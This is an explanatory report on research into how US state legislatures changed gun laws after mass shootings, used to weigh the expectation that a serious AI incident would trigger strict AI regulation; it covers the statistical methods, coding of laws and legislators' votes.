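# What Lawmaking After Mass Shootings Suggests About AI Regulation After an Incident

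## Mass shootings, state gun laws and the idea of an AI warning shot

A mass shooting is an attack in which a gunman kills or wounds several people. Such attacks account for a small part of gun violence in the United States, but much of the argument about gun law is about them. After the Columbine High School shooting in Colorado in 1999, some groups called for new restrictions while others pushed to loosen the existing ones. Economists and political scientists have since measured what legislators, voters and campaigners did after mass shootings.

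Their work also bears on AI regulation. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI expect governments to do little until a "warning shot", an incident in which an AI system causes serious, visible harm, and then to regulate strictly. This expectation rests on a more general belief that shocking events lead to restrictive laws. There have so far been few AI incidents that could test that belief, but there have been dozens of mass shootings, spread over decades and across fifty states with their own legislatures. If shootings regularly led to stricter gun laws, that would be some reason to expect the same for AI. If they led to no change, or to looser laws, anyone counting on a warning shot would need to explain why AI is different.

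### Counting mass shootings

There is no agreed definition of a mass shooting. The Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024) compares a dozen definitions, which produce very different counts. The FBI tracks "active shooter incidents", in which someone is killing or trying to kill people in a populated place and the police could still affect the outcome. It found 40 of these with at least three victims dead between 2021 and 2023. The Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit that logs gun incidents from public sources, counts any incident in which gunfire hits four or more people, whether or not anybody dies and whatever the motive. It counted 1,965 over the same three years.

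Death tolls depend just as much on the definition used. *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.* (Gramlich, 2026) reports 23 deaths in 2024 under the FBI's definition and 510 under the Gun Violence Archive's.

The most useful definition of a mass shooting for studying lawmaking comes from *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019), which compares state gun laws before and after shootings. The paper defines a mass shooting as a single, continuous incident, unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime, in which the shooter kills four or more other people with a firearm. This report uses that definition from here on, except where a study sets its own threshold. The paper's own analysis also requires that at least three of the dead were neither relatives nor partners of the shooter, which excludes killings within a family.

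The threshold affects what a study can find. Under the Archive's definition, most of the sample consists of shootings that few people outside the area heard about, so averaging hides any effect of the notorious ones. A minimum of four deaths limits the sample to prominent shootings, but these are so rare that the statistics are unreliable. The Congressional Research Service raises this problem of rarity about research on preventing shootings, and it applies equally to research on the laws that follow them.

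By Luca and colleagues' definition, mass shootings accounted for about 0.13% of US gun deaths between 1989 and 2014 (fewer than 100 of some 30,000 a year) and 0.34% of gun murders. More than half of the gun deaths were suicides. Gramlich reports 44,447 gun deaths in 2024, 62% of them suicides. Even by the Archive's very broad count, mass shootings accounted for only a little over 1% of that year's gun deaths.

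This tiny share is largely why mass shootings are a good test. A legislature that cared only about reducing gun deaths would hardly react to a mass shooting and would focus on suicide and ordinary homicide instead. So if legislators do react, they are probably responding to the attention the event drew, since the size of the underlying problem has barely changed. People who expect an AI warning shot expect something similar, an event that influences law out of proportion to its death toll.

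### Who writes gun law

Most American gun law is state law. Federal law sets a minimum by placing some restrictions on the gun trade, on possession by people it regards as dangerous, and on certain types of weapon and ammunition. States add to that minimum to varying degrees, with rules on who may buy and own a gun, which guns people may have in which places, how owners must store them and what training owners need. Cities and counties matter less than they once did because many state legislatures have passed laws that override local gun rules.

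Congress rarely passes gun laws. *The prospects for gun policy change following mass shootings* (Merry, 2023) describes the law it passed in 2022, after the shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, as its first significant gun legislation since the 1990s. The states are much more active, so looking only at Congress can give the impression that shootings have no effect on law. State laws also change in both directions. In this report, a tightening law makes gun rules stricter and a loosening law makes them less strict, and neither term implies approval or disapproval. Sponsors of loosening laws also regard them as an answer to the shootings, for instance when they want to let more people carry guns for protection.

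### Why one event might change the law

Political scientists were explaining how sudden events change policy well before anyone studied mass shootings quantitatively. Three of their ideas recur throughout the debate.

The first is the focusing event, a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* from studies of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland (2019), *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines such an event as one that is rare, does harm, hits a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public simultaneously, and includes a massive shooting among its examples. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody knows how focal an event was until its effects have played out, which in his own research meant watching the following two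 years. He expects such an event to draw more attention to the issue, but not necessarily to produce a law. It can break a deadlock, speed up an existing trend, or do nothing. A review of this literature, Signé (2026), *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, lists the conditions that Birkland found to matter: whether the public already cared about the subject, how clear the causes and harms were, and whether organised groups were ready to mobilise.

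The idea of a policy window, a short period when changing the law is unusually possible, comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on federal policymaking in the United States. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon saw three processes running more or less independently. Problems gain and lose attention. Specialists draft proposals and spend years making them workable and acceptable. Politicians become more or less willing to act as elections and the public mood change. Major change needs a prominent problem, a ready proposal and willing politicians at the same time, and most windows close before anyone has used them. Because attention moves on much faster than anyone can write a good bill, advocates prepare the bill first and then, in Kingdon's phrase, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". For guns, the prediction is that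 a law passed soon after a shooting will usually be one that somebody had already prepared, and that it will pass where the people in power already wanted something like it.

Signé describes a model by Herweg and colleagues that splits Kingdon's window into an "agenda window," when a problem becomes a proposal, and a "decision window," when the proposal becomes policy. In a state legislature, that is roughly the difference between a bill and a law. A shooting might well open the agenda window in almost every state but the decision window in only a few, which is a good reason to count bills and laws separately.

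Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at much longer periods. Their theory, punctuated equilibrium, is that policy in most areas hardly changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. In the quiet years, a small circle of officials, experts and interest groups controls policy in the area, helped by a favourable public image. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. Civilian nuclear power had one for as long as people associated it with economic progress and technical skill, and began to lose it when opponents linked nuclear power to danger and environmental damage. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give US crime policy as another case. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together, Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled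 in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

The theory predicts that laws and budgets will change in bigger jumps than hearings, news coverage or the introduction of bills, because rules that make it hard to pass a law hold back change until the pressure is strong enough to overcome them. Baumgartner and colleagues list firearms control among the fields in which other researchers have found this pattern. They also concede that nobody can foresee when the next jump will come or what it will produce.

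None of these theories predicts whether gun laws will become stricter or looser after a shooting. Birkland predicts attention, Kingdon an opportunity, and Baumgartner and Jones an occasional large change, and each of these is compatible with either result. Baumgartner and Jones do say that newcomers to an issue mostly want to change the status quo, but the status quo on guns is strict in some states and lax in others. Birkland explains that after a disaster, people who already favour a policy present the event as proof that the lack of that policy caused the damage. After a shooting, one legislator might say that the killer should never have been able to buy the rifle, and another that an armed teacher would have stopped him. Over time the event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its goals. The direction of the law must depend on something else, and the obvious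 candidate is who holds power when the event happens.

### How to tell what a shooting caused

Legislators introduce gun bills every year, whether or not there has been a mass shooting. To estimate a shooting's effect on lawmaking, researchers mostly use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places where an event occurred with the change in places where it did not.

Take two invented states, Ash and Birch, whose legislators each introduce 20 gun bills in one year. A mass shooting then happens in Ash. The next year legislators introduce 30 gun bills in Ash and 24 in Birch. Anyone looking at Ash alone would credit the shooting with ten extra bills. But Birch had no shooting and still gained four. Perhaps a two-year legislative term had just begun, which is when legislators introduce the most bills, or perhaps a national campaign was under way. The method treats Birch's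 change as an estimate of what would have happened in Ash anyway, and subtracts it:

(30 − 20) − (24 − 20) = 6 extra bills.

The same comparison can be made in proportions. The number of bills grew by a factor of 1.5 in Ash and 1.2 in Birch. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the shooting raised the number of bills by 25%. Luca and colleagues also work with proportions, but they compare all fifty states over many years.

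The comparison assumes that, without the shooting, Ash would have changed as Birch did. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assumption is more plausible for shootings than for most events, because where and when they happen is close to random. It would be odd if gunmen tended to strike in states whose legislatures were about to take up gun law anyway.

However, the method misses any reaction that the two states share. Suppose that three of Birch's four extra bills were themselves a reaction to the shooting in Ash, which Birch's legislators had seen on the national news. Then only one of the four was ordinary drift and the shooting added nine bills in Ash, but the method still gives an estimate of six. If a shooting affected every state equally, the method would show no effect at all. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they may understate the total impact for this reason. They found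 no significant spillovers into neighbouring states, but that check cannot detect a reaction that is the same across the country. Estimates of this kind measure only the extra response close to the event, so they could understate the total response to an AI incident that the whole country hears about at once.

### Warning shots

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or breaches a safety limit. A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that makes governments or the public take AI risk much more seriously. People who hope for one generally think that a far worse event is possible later, that argument alone has not moved governments enough, and that visible harm would persuade them while there was still time to act. They don't want anyone to be hurt, but think a small disaster might prevent a large one. Whether the record of state gun laws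 after mass shootings supports this idea depends on how similar the two cases are.

An incident counts as a "warning shot" only if people respond to it, much as Birkland can call an event focal only in hindsight. Warning shots therefore change minds by definition. The open questions are how often AI incidents become warning shots and whether the greater concern then leads to legislation.

There is a little evidence on whether public attention to AI leads to political attention. Signé reports that a 2024 study by Schiff found that discussion of AI on social media shaped the agenda of Congress, but only when people were discussing the economic side of AI. Public discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such effect, even though policymakers themselves were paying more attention to ethics. If that holds for incidents too, political attention after an incident may depend a good deal on whether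 the public sees it as a matter of jobs and money or of safety.

### The kinds of evidence

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen, Kappelman and Thompson, 2025) describes conflicting findings on how mass shootings affect public opinion, people's behaviour and state regulation.

Counts of state bills and laws are the most direct test of the general belief, since they show whether legislatures did more after a shooting and, once someone has sorted the laws, whether they tightened or loosened gun laws. Records of individual votes can show whether legislators changed their minds, which the counts cannot. If a legislator whose own district suffered a shooting votes the same way as before, then any new law came from people who already wanted it. Surveys and election results show whether voters changed their views and whether they rewarded or punished politicians. News coverage and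 internet searches show how long people kept paying attention, and so roughly how long a policy window stays open. Campaign money gives evidence about the opposition, because groups that stand to lose from a new law can spend more when it becomes more likely to pass. Studies of single cases, such as one state that acted after a shooting and another that did not, can trace the sequence of decisions, which averages cannot, but they are weak evidence of how often that sequence occurs.

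The evidence on AI incidents is more limited. The incidents are recent and differ greatly from one another, and there is seldom an equivalent of Birch, a similar place that the event did not affect. Researchers can mostly only describe what governments did next and argue about whether those governments would have done it anyway.

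## Counts of state gun bills and laws

The most detailed count of state gun legislation after mass shootings is by Luca and colleagues (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2020). They searched a legal database for firearm bills introduced in state legislatures between 1990 and 2014 and found 20,409, of which 3,199 became law. They matched these to 169 mass shootings, which killed 940 people between 1989 and 2014. About one in eight of the 1,250 state-years (50 states over 25 years) had a mass shooting.

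"The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy" found that legislators introduce more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state, and that Republican-controlled legislatures also pass more laws loosening gun restrictions. It found no significant rise in laws tightening restrictions under either party. That last result matters most for the expectation that shocking events lead to restriction, but it is also the least certain of the three.

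### Sorting the laws

Luca and colleagues hired paralegals through the freelance marketplace Upwork to classify the laws. Two of them separately read a summary of each law and marked it as tightening, loosening, both, neutral or uncertain. A new felony for firing a gun near a school counts as tightening, and a cut in the minimum age for buying a handgun from 21 to 18 counts as loosening. A law that requires a licence to run a gun show but drops the waiting period for buyers with a carry permit counts as both. A law that lets parole officers carry a loaded gun on the way to work is neutral, because it does not affect the general public.

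The researchers classified a set of laws themselves by reading the full text, and paid the coders a bonus for matching those classifications. The coders were right 93% of the time when both called a law tightening and 90% of the time when both called it loosening.

The two coders classified only about 52% of the laws the same way. They agreed that 872 laws tightened gun rules, 312 loosened them, and 497 were neutral, mixed or unclear. They disagreed about the other 1,518. The analysis of direction includes only the 1,184 laws, 37% of the total, that both coders said tightened or both said loosened gun rules.

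Both coders labeled a law known to be loosening as "tightening" in only 12 of 562 pairs of answers. More often, one coder was right and the other was unsure or thought the law did both. One such law barred cities and counties from suing gun makers, and the researchers suspect that the word "bars" made it sound like a restriction. Pairs of coders correctly identified about 67% of the tightening laws in the test set and 60% of the loosening ones, so the study undercounts both kinds, loosening laws slightly more. Undercounting alone would not produce a false rise after shootings unless laws passed after a shooting are easier to classify.

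### The model

Luca and colleagues used a Poisson model, a standard tool for outcomes that are counts, such as 0, 1 or 14 bills. In simplified notation it is:

E[Policy(s, t)] = exp(α(s) + λ(t) + β × Shoot(s, t−1) + δ × X(s, t))

Policy(s, t) is the number of gun bills that legislators in state s introduced in year t, or the number of gun laws they passed, and E[…] is its expected value. "exp" means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets.

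α(s) is a constant for each state, the "state effect". It absorbs whatever is always true of a state, for example that California legislators introduce a great many gun bills every year. λ(t) is a constant for each year, the "year effect", and absorbs whatever raises or lowers the count in all states at once. Shoot(s, t−1) equals 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 if it did not. The one-year lag is there because most legislatures cannot act until their next session. X(s, t) stands for a set of other facts about the state in that year, including which party controls the legislature, the governor's party, unemployment and whether the legislature held a regular session. δ is the set of weights on those facts.

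β is the quantity of interest. Adding numbers inside exp multiplies the results outside it, so a shooting multiplies the expected count by exp(β), whatever the state's usual level. If β were 0.143, the multiplier would be about 1.15. A state on course for 20 bills would get 23, and a state on course for 100 would get 115.

State and year effects extend difference-in-differences to fifty states at once. The state effects compare each state with itself in other years, and the year effects subtract changes shared by all the states.

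### More bills

The estimate of β for bills is 0.143, which means a mass shooting raises the number of gun bills in that state by about 15% the next year. The standard error is 0.069, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 32%, so some rise is likely but its size is uncertain. The average state-year had 16.3 gun bills, so the increase is about 2.4 bills. A few very busy legislatures pull that average up, and for a state at the median of 10 bills, the increase is one or two.

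Deadlier shootings had larger effects. When the model uses the number of deaths instead of the yes-or-no variable, each death adds 2.3% to the number of bills. Four deaths would mean about 10% more bills, and ten deaths about 26% more.

The increase in bills held up under several checks. The researchers assigned fake shootings at random to state-years without a real one, re-ran the model, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real shootings produced a stronger result than more than 99% of the fake ones. Removing any single state made little difference. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment helped predict where a mass shooting would happen, and the previous year's gun bills and laws did not. The researchers also repeated the analysis on two-year blocks, to allow for the surge of bills at the start of each two-year term, and found an increase of about 3.5 bills per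 block.

Television news seems to account for much of the response. Luca and colleagues measured how long the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC spent on gun stories in the ten days from each shooting. Each hour of coverage was associated with 13% more bills the next year. After controlling for coverage, a shooting was associated with only about 7% more bills, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The summary figures imply that coverage totaled less than 18 minutes in more than half of the state-years with a shooting. The five shootings with the most coverage were those at Sandy Hook Elementary School, Virginia Tech, Columbine, a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, and a constituents' meeting held by the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords. Since the networks give more time to shootings with more deaths, the data cannot show whether legislators were reacting to the coverage or to the death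 toll.

The study estimates that about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides would have as much effect on bills as one death in a mass shooting. The estimate comes from a model that includes both death rates per 100,000 residents. The coefficient was 1.427 for mass shooting deaths and 0.011 for ordinary homicides, a ratio of about 130 (other versions of the model give about 100). But the 0.011 has a standard error of 0.048, so the true effect of ordinary homicides could be zero or nearly ten times the estimate. If it is zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and at the higher value the ratio is about 14. Luca and colleagues call the comparison suggestive and list several caveats. The results support the claim that legislators react much more strongly to a death in a mass shooting than to other gun murders, but they don't show how many times more strongly.

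The 15% increase covers every kind of firearm bill, including bills to loosen the rules. The coders classified only enacted laws by direction, so the study doesn't show how many of the extra bills would have tightened the rules and how many would have loosened them. *Financial Firepower* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2025) misreads the figure as an increase in "gun safety legislation" that legislatures then rarely enact. The Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, has rated over 15,000 state gun bills from 2011 onwards by direction, and these ratings could show the split for later years. Chen and colleagues used them to study how legislators voted.

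### Which laws passed

The number of gun bills rose by 48% after a shooting where Republicans controlled both chambers of the legislature and by 11% where Democrats did. The 11% rise is not statistically significant, but the difference between the two rises is. Luca and colleagues take this to mean that Republicans introduced more bills, but the count includes bills from members of both parties, whichever one controlled the legislature. Democrats in the minority have good reason to introduce bills to tighten gun laws after a shooting, even if those bills have no chance of passing, so they may have contributed to the 48% rise.

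Enacted laws are a better guide than bills to what the majority wanted, because a law has to pass. The total number of gun laws rose by 32% under Republican control and 7% under Democratic control, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The contrast is clearer when the laws are split into those that tighten gun restrictions and those that loosen them. The table gives the study's coefficients as percentage changes in the year after a shooting, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

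| Kind of law | Legislature | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening | All | −5% | −22% to +16% |
| Tightening | Democratic | +1% | −24% to +33% |
| Tightening | Republican | 0% | −37% to +59% |
| Loosening | All | +29% | −7% to +81% |
| Loosening | Democratic | −22% | −63% to +68% |
| Loosening | Republican | +123% | +34% to +270% |

Only the last row is statistically distinguishable from no change. The study's text puts the increase at 115%, its coefficients imply between 123% and 135% depending on the controls, and its abstract says that the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubles. These differences are much smaller than the width of the interval.

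The doubling starts from a very low base. The average state passed 0.25 loosening laws a year, or one every four years, and a 115% increase raises that to about 0.54, or roughly one every two years. Republican legislatures pass loosening laws more often than average, but even from a base of 0.4 a year, a mass shooting would add less than half a law. Republicans controlled the legislature in about a third of state-years, so if shootings were spread evenly, only around 50 state-years combined Republican control with a recent shooting. On these figures, mass shootings led to something like 15 to 25 extra loosening laws nationwide over 25 years. The real number is probably higher, because the coders missed about four in ten loosening laws, but it is still small.

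Tightening laws were much more common throughout, averaging 0.70 per state per year, nearly three times the figure for loosening laws. Applied to the averages, the estimates give about 0.67 tightening laws and 0.32 loosening laws in the year after a shooting. The effect of shootings was to raise the rate of loosening under Republicans, from a low level. The estimates do not support UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*, a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, which says that the laws states adopted after a mass shooting were more likely to loosen gun regulation than to tighten it.

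The study did not detect an increase in tightening laws after mass shootings, but this is weak evidence of no effect because the intervals in the table are wide. Under Democratic control, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a third. A rise of a third would be twice the estimated effect on bills, and most people would call it substantial. The interval for Republican legislatures is wider still.

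Shootings that killed ten or more people did significantly raise the number of tightening laws, under both Democrats and Republicans. This result appears in a footnote because it depends on only 11 state-years, and a couple of unusual states could produce it. Still, these shootings are the closest in the study to what believers in a warning shot have in mind, which is something on the scale of Sandy Hook. The typical shooting in the data killed four or five people and dropped out of the national news within days.

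### The national response

As in the example of the invented states Ash and Birch, the model misses any reaction that states share, because the year effects absorb it. Luca and colleagues had Sandy Hook particularly in mind, and the chart of bills per year in their slides includes the question "Sandy Hook Effect?".

The researchers generally found no effects in nearby states, with one exception. Republican legislatures passed about 23% fewer tightening laws in the year after a shooting in a neighbouring state. But this was one of twelve such estimates, and it disappeared when the researchers defined nearby states by Census region instead of shared borders, so it may well be due to chance.

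*State gun-control laws have surged after high-profile mass shootings* (2022), a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a rough idea of what the year effects conceal. It used a database of state laws from RAND, a policy research organisation. In 2010 and 2011 combined, nine states passed laws tightening gun control. In 2013, the year after the Aurora and Sandy Hook shootings, 16 states and the District of Columbia did. After the Orlando and Las Vegas massacres and two school shootings in 2018, 18 states and the District passed 58 such laws in two years. Democrats held the majority in all but four of those places, and Republican-controlled Florida was one of the exceptions.

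The Post found the opposite pattern for laws that loosened gun restrictions. Ten states passed them in the year before the 2012 shootings, but only four did in 2013 and four in 2014. States tended to pass such laws during lulls between notorious shootings and to pass fewer just after one.

Luca and colleagues found more loosening after shootings, but both findings can be true because the two analyses measure different things. The Post looked at national totals after a few very famous shootings. Luca and colleagues looked at all 169, most of them obscure, and asked whether a state with its own shooting did more than other states did in the same year. A famous massacre could discourage loosening across the country, while a less famous shooting in, say, a Republican state could prompt that state to let more people carry guns. The Post's finding on tightening also fits the footnote about shootings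 with ten or more deaths.

However, the Post's analysis has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the shooting, because every state hears about a famous massacre. The number of states in which one party held both chambers and the governorship also rose from 20 in 2002 to 37 in 2022, which makes it easier to pass laws that tighten or loosen gun rules. The jump from nine states in two years to sixteen in one year is large enough that Sandy Hook probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

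Neither analysis weights laws by importance. In June 2022, a week after the Uvalde shooting, New York passed a package of ten bills that included raising the minimum age for buying a semi-automatic rifle to 21 and banning most civilians from buying bullet-resistant body armour. A simple count would record that package as ten bills and Texas's 2021 repeal of the requirement for a licence or training to carry a handgun as one law, though the repeal affected gun owners throughout a very large state. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that since Sandy Hook states had passed 165 tightening laws and 39 loosening ones, and also that 14 states had loosened their rules on carrying concealed guns since 2012 while none had tightened them. These counts alone don't show whether gun rules became tighter or looser overall, because that depends on how much each law matters.

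Luca and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that legislators pass trivial laws after a shooting to look busy. They found no significant change in the number of neutral laws, such as those that change which official stores a record.

The method also misses laws passed later, because it looks only at the year after a shooting. In a 2022 article, Poliquin, one of the study's three researchers, cites the Texas law as an example of states loosening gun laws after a shooting, here the 2019 one at a Walmart in El Paso. The law passed two years after that shooting, so the method would not have connected the two.

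### Why Republicans acted and Democrats did not

The researchers' explanation is issue ownership, a party's reputation, among its own voters or in general, for handling an issue well. This reputation gives the party a reason to act when the issue is prominent. The idea comes from research on elections, which suggests that parties campaign on the subjects where voters already trust them.

Applied to guns, the argument is that a mass shooting makes gun policy prominent for a while, which gives Republican legislators more reason to act than Democratic ones. In the years of the study, Republican voters mostly wanted wider gun rights, often believed that wider gun rights reduced crime, and were more likely than Democratic voters to write letters, give money or otherwise act on the issue. A Republican legislator could therefore please the party's voters by widening gun rights while they were paying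 attention. Democratic legislators had less to gain because fewer of their voters judged them on guns. After a shooting at Santa Fe High School in 2018, for example, Texas expanded a programme that trains school staff to carry weapons, and the Republican legislator Tony Tinderholt argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns".

Luca and colleagues did not test this directly, and they acknowledge other possibilities. Republican legislators may simply prefer looser rules and use a shooting as an opening to pass them, with no thought of reputation. Poliquin leans towards this account in the 2022 article, describing mass shootings as an opportunity for both sides to propose bills that fit their ideology, with Republicans blaming the individual shooter and Democrats blaming social conditions and policy. Ideology explains well why the Republican laws loosened rules, but on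 its own it also predicts more tightening under Democrats, which the study did not find. Issue ownership offers a possible reason for this difference between the parties.

Another possible explanation is pressure from constituents. If that were the cause, states where more people own guns would be expected to loosen their gun laws more often after shootings. There are no good annual figures on gun ownership by state, so the researchers used the share of suicides that involve a gun, a proxy other scholars have used. The response to shootings did not vary significantly with this share, so they concluded that support for guns was not the main cause.

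The test behind that conclusion is weak. The share of suicides committed with a gun is a rough measure of gun ownership, which is itself a rough measure of opinion. Legislators may also worry more about the few gun owners who vote in Republican primaries than about gun owners in general. Adding the measure to the model alongside party control tripled the standard error of the Republican estimate, which suggests that the data cannot separate the two influences well.

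Organised groups may also matter. Luca and colleagues cite research from 2006 which found that gun control organisations had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association, the largest gun owners' group. Republican control, gun ownership and strong gun groups tend to occur in the same states, so it is hard to tell from average counts of laws which of them leads to more loosening. Evidence on individual legislators helps a little. Chen and colleagues found that legislators whose own districts suffered a shooting did not change how they voted on guns, so the extra laws loosening gun rules probably came from majorities that already favoured them and chose that moment to pass them.

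### After 2014

Issue ownership can change. If this explanation is right and Democratic voters began to care about guns as much as Republican voters do, Democratic legislatures should start to tighten gun laws after shootings. Developments since 2014 make this plausible. Everytown for Gun Safety, founded after Sandy Hook with money from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, has become a serious political force, and student activism after the 2018 Parkland shooting led several states to tighten their laws.

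UCLA Anderson Review cites the 42 tightening laws and 14 loosening laws of 2020 as a sign of the change. The ratio was nearly the same in the earlier study, with 872 tightening and 312 loosening laws, or about 35 and 12 a year. Different people made the two counts by different rules, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that the balance between the two kinds of law had shifted.

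Better evidence comes from a later panel study, a dissertation chapter in *Why Parkland, Not Pulse?* (Markarian 2022). It covers 137 mass shootings from 1990 to 2020 and examines whether the race of the victims affects what legislatures do. The title refers to two shootings in Florida. The Parkland shooting killed 17 people and led to a new state gun law within weeks. The 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed nearly three times as many people but did not lead to one.

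Markarian used a database that records which of 133 restrictive gun provisions, such as background checks for private sales, each state has in a given year. The study measures the change in a state's total from the end of the year before a shooting to the end of the year after it. Its model includes state and year effects, as in the earlier study, but counts deaths separately by the victims' race and ethnicity. Ten deaths of white victims were associated with about 1.5 additional provisions. Ten deaths of victims from racial and ethnic minorities were associated with a decrease of 0.3 to 0.5 provisions, which was not distinguishable from zero in most versions of the model.

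Where Democrats controlled the state government, ten white deaths were associated with 2.3 to 3 extra provisions. The estimates for states with divided government were higher, at 3 to 3.7, but much less precise. Republican states had the lowest estimates, although the gap between them and Democratic states was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Issue ownership would predict this clear response from Democrats if they had begun to own the issue. But the chapter does not compare earlier years with later ones, so it cannot show that anything changed after 2014.

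Markarian's study also differs from the earlier one in ways that could explain the different result without any change in politics. One law can add many provisions, so a large package that counts as a single law for Luca and colleagues may count as ten or more here. The window is also longer, at two years, which gives slower legislatures time to act. And because the model counts deaths, a few very deadly shootings strongly influence the estimate. This again fits the footnote in which only shootings with ten or more deaths raised the number of tightening laws. The average shooting in Markarian's data killed about five white people and two or three others, which implies an increase of roughly 0.65 provisions under the model. States added an average of 0.85 provisions over any two-year span.

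Under Republican control, deaths of white people were still associated with slightly more restriction, and the chapter finds no clear sign that gun laws loosened after shootings. The measure may partly explain this, because most Republican states have few of the 133 provisions to repeal, and a law that arms teachers may not change any of them.

The cause of the result about race is hard to establish. Markarian argues that legislators and the people who influence them are more likely to blame gun policy when the victims are white. The result held after controlling for school shootings and victims under 18, although the estimate for ten white deaths fell to between 1.1 and 1.2 provisions. But the model does not control for news coverage, which Luca and colleagues found was correlated with the number of bills. If television gives more time to shootings with white victims, the result may partly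 reflect that coverage.

In another chapter of the dissertation, which tracks individual sponsors of gun bills, Markarian found that Democratic legislators sponsored more gun bills after mass shootings, while Republican legislators sponsored fewer after shootings with white victims. If that was also true before 2015, Democrats probably sponsored some of the extra bills in the 48% rise under Republican control, and the laws that loosened gun restrictions would be stronger evidence of a Republican response than the bills are.

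## How individual legislators voted

The idea of a warning shot is that seeing the harm will persuade some lawmakers who had seen no need to act. If mass shootings persuade any legislators in this way, the most likely are those whose own constituents died.

Chen and colleagues tested this with roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. In the March 2026 version of their study, they scored 14,585 state legislators on gun policy from 2011 to 2022 and followed the 90 whose districts had a mass shooting. On average, those 90 voted much as they had before.

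### Scoring legislators on guns

The scores start from the Giffords Law Center's ratings of state gun bills, which mark each as strengthening, weakening or not changing a state's gun control. Among California's 2013 bills, for example, the centre rated one as strengthening because it let families ask for an order suspending a relative's access to guns. It rated another as weakening because it let manufacturers return some handguns to the state's approved list without new tests.

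Giffords campaigns for stricter laws, so its ratings could be slanted. To check, the researchers had assistants rate a sample of the bills themselves. The assistants agreed with Giffords on 73.5% of the bills, only a little less than the 80% on which they agreed with each other. Most of the mismatches involved bills that the assistants called neutral, many of them budget bills, which Giffords had rated on the basis of a particular clause. Errors of that kind make the scores less precise, but they distort them less than rating a bill in the wrong direction would.

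The next step is to work out which of any two legislators is the more permissive on guns. The study uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and ranks things from head-to-head comparisons, much as one might rank chess players from their games. Written so that a higher number means more permissive, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = λ(i) − λ(j)

Here p is the probability that legislator i takes a more permissive position than legislator j, and λ is each legislator's score. The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal, 73% if i's score is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. The researchers look for the scores that make the actual voting record most likely.

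The model assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not. When a chamber of 150 members splits 90 to 60 on a bill, that one vote produces 5,400 pairs of legislators who disagreed. In a year with few gun votes, a single big bill can therefore change a legislator's score a lot.

This sort of comparison only places legislators relative to colleagues who voted on the same bills, and legislators in Texas and California never vote on the same bills. The researchers therefore anchor the scores to a scale of general left-right ideology that the political scientists Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty built for state legislators. A lower number on the resulting Gun Issue Score means more support for gun restrictions. Comparisons between states are reliable only to the extent that general ideology matches views on guns. This limitation matters less for measuring the effect of shootings, because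 the researchers look at how each legislator's score changes over time.

The scores look sensible at the extremes. In an article about the study, Kappelman and Chen identify the most permissive legislator as John Tobia, a Florida Republican who cast the only vote in his chamber against a gun control bill introduced after Sandy Hook. The most restrictive is Daniel Hernandez, an Arizona Democrat who was at the 2011 shooting of Gabrielle Giffords and helped save her life. A 2025 version of the study compared its scores for California legislators with the National Rifle Association's letter grades. The correlation was −0.84, negative because that version reversed the scale and gave higher scores to more restrictive legislators.

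### Legislators with and without a shooting

The 53 shootings in the study happened in different years, which is a problem for ordinary difference-in-differences. A single regression on all of them would include legislators exposed to a shooting in 2013 in the comparison group for a shooting in 2018, even though the earlier shooting might still have been influencing their votes.

The researchers avoid this with a stacked design. They build a separate dataset for each shooting, containing the legislators who represented the district where it happened and legislators whose districts had no mass shooting during the period. Then they align these datasets by the number of years before or after the shooting, combine them and estimate one average effect.

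Because the scores are annual, the year of a shooting counts as the first year after it if the shooting happened between January and June. If it happened later, the next year counts as the first. The main analysis includes only legislators who have votes from both before and after the shooting, so it leaves out anyone who took office just afterwards or left just before.

### Almost no change

The average effect in the first year was 0.024, a very slight move towards permissiveness, with a standard error of 0.065 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.152. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.732, so the estimate is about 3% of a standard deviation, and the interval runs from a shift of about 14% towards restriction to a shift of about 21% towards permissiveness.

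Kappelman and Chen say this rules out any shift larger than about a fifth of the typical difference between legislators who favour gun rights and those who favour gun control. This description understates the precision, because the parties are more than one standard deviation apart. If half of all legislators sat at one point on the scale and half at another, the two points would be two standard deviations apart, and the interval would rule out any shift larger than a tenth of the gap.

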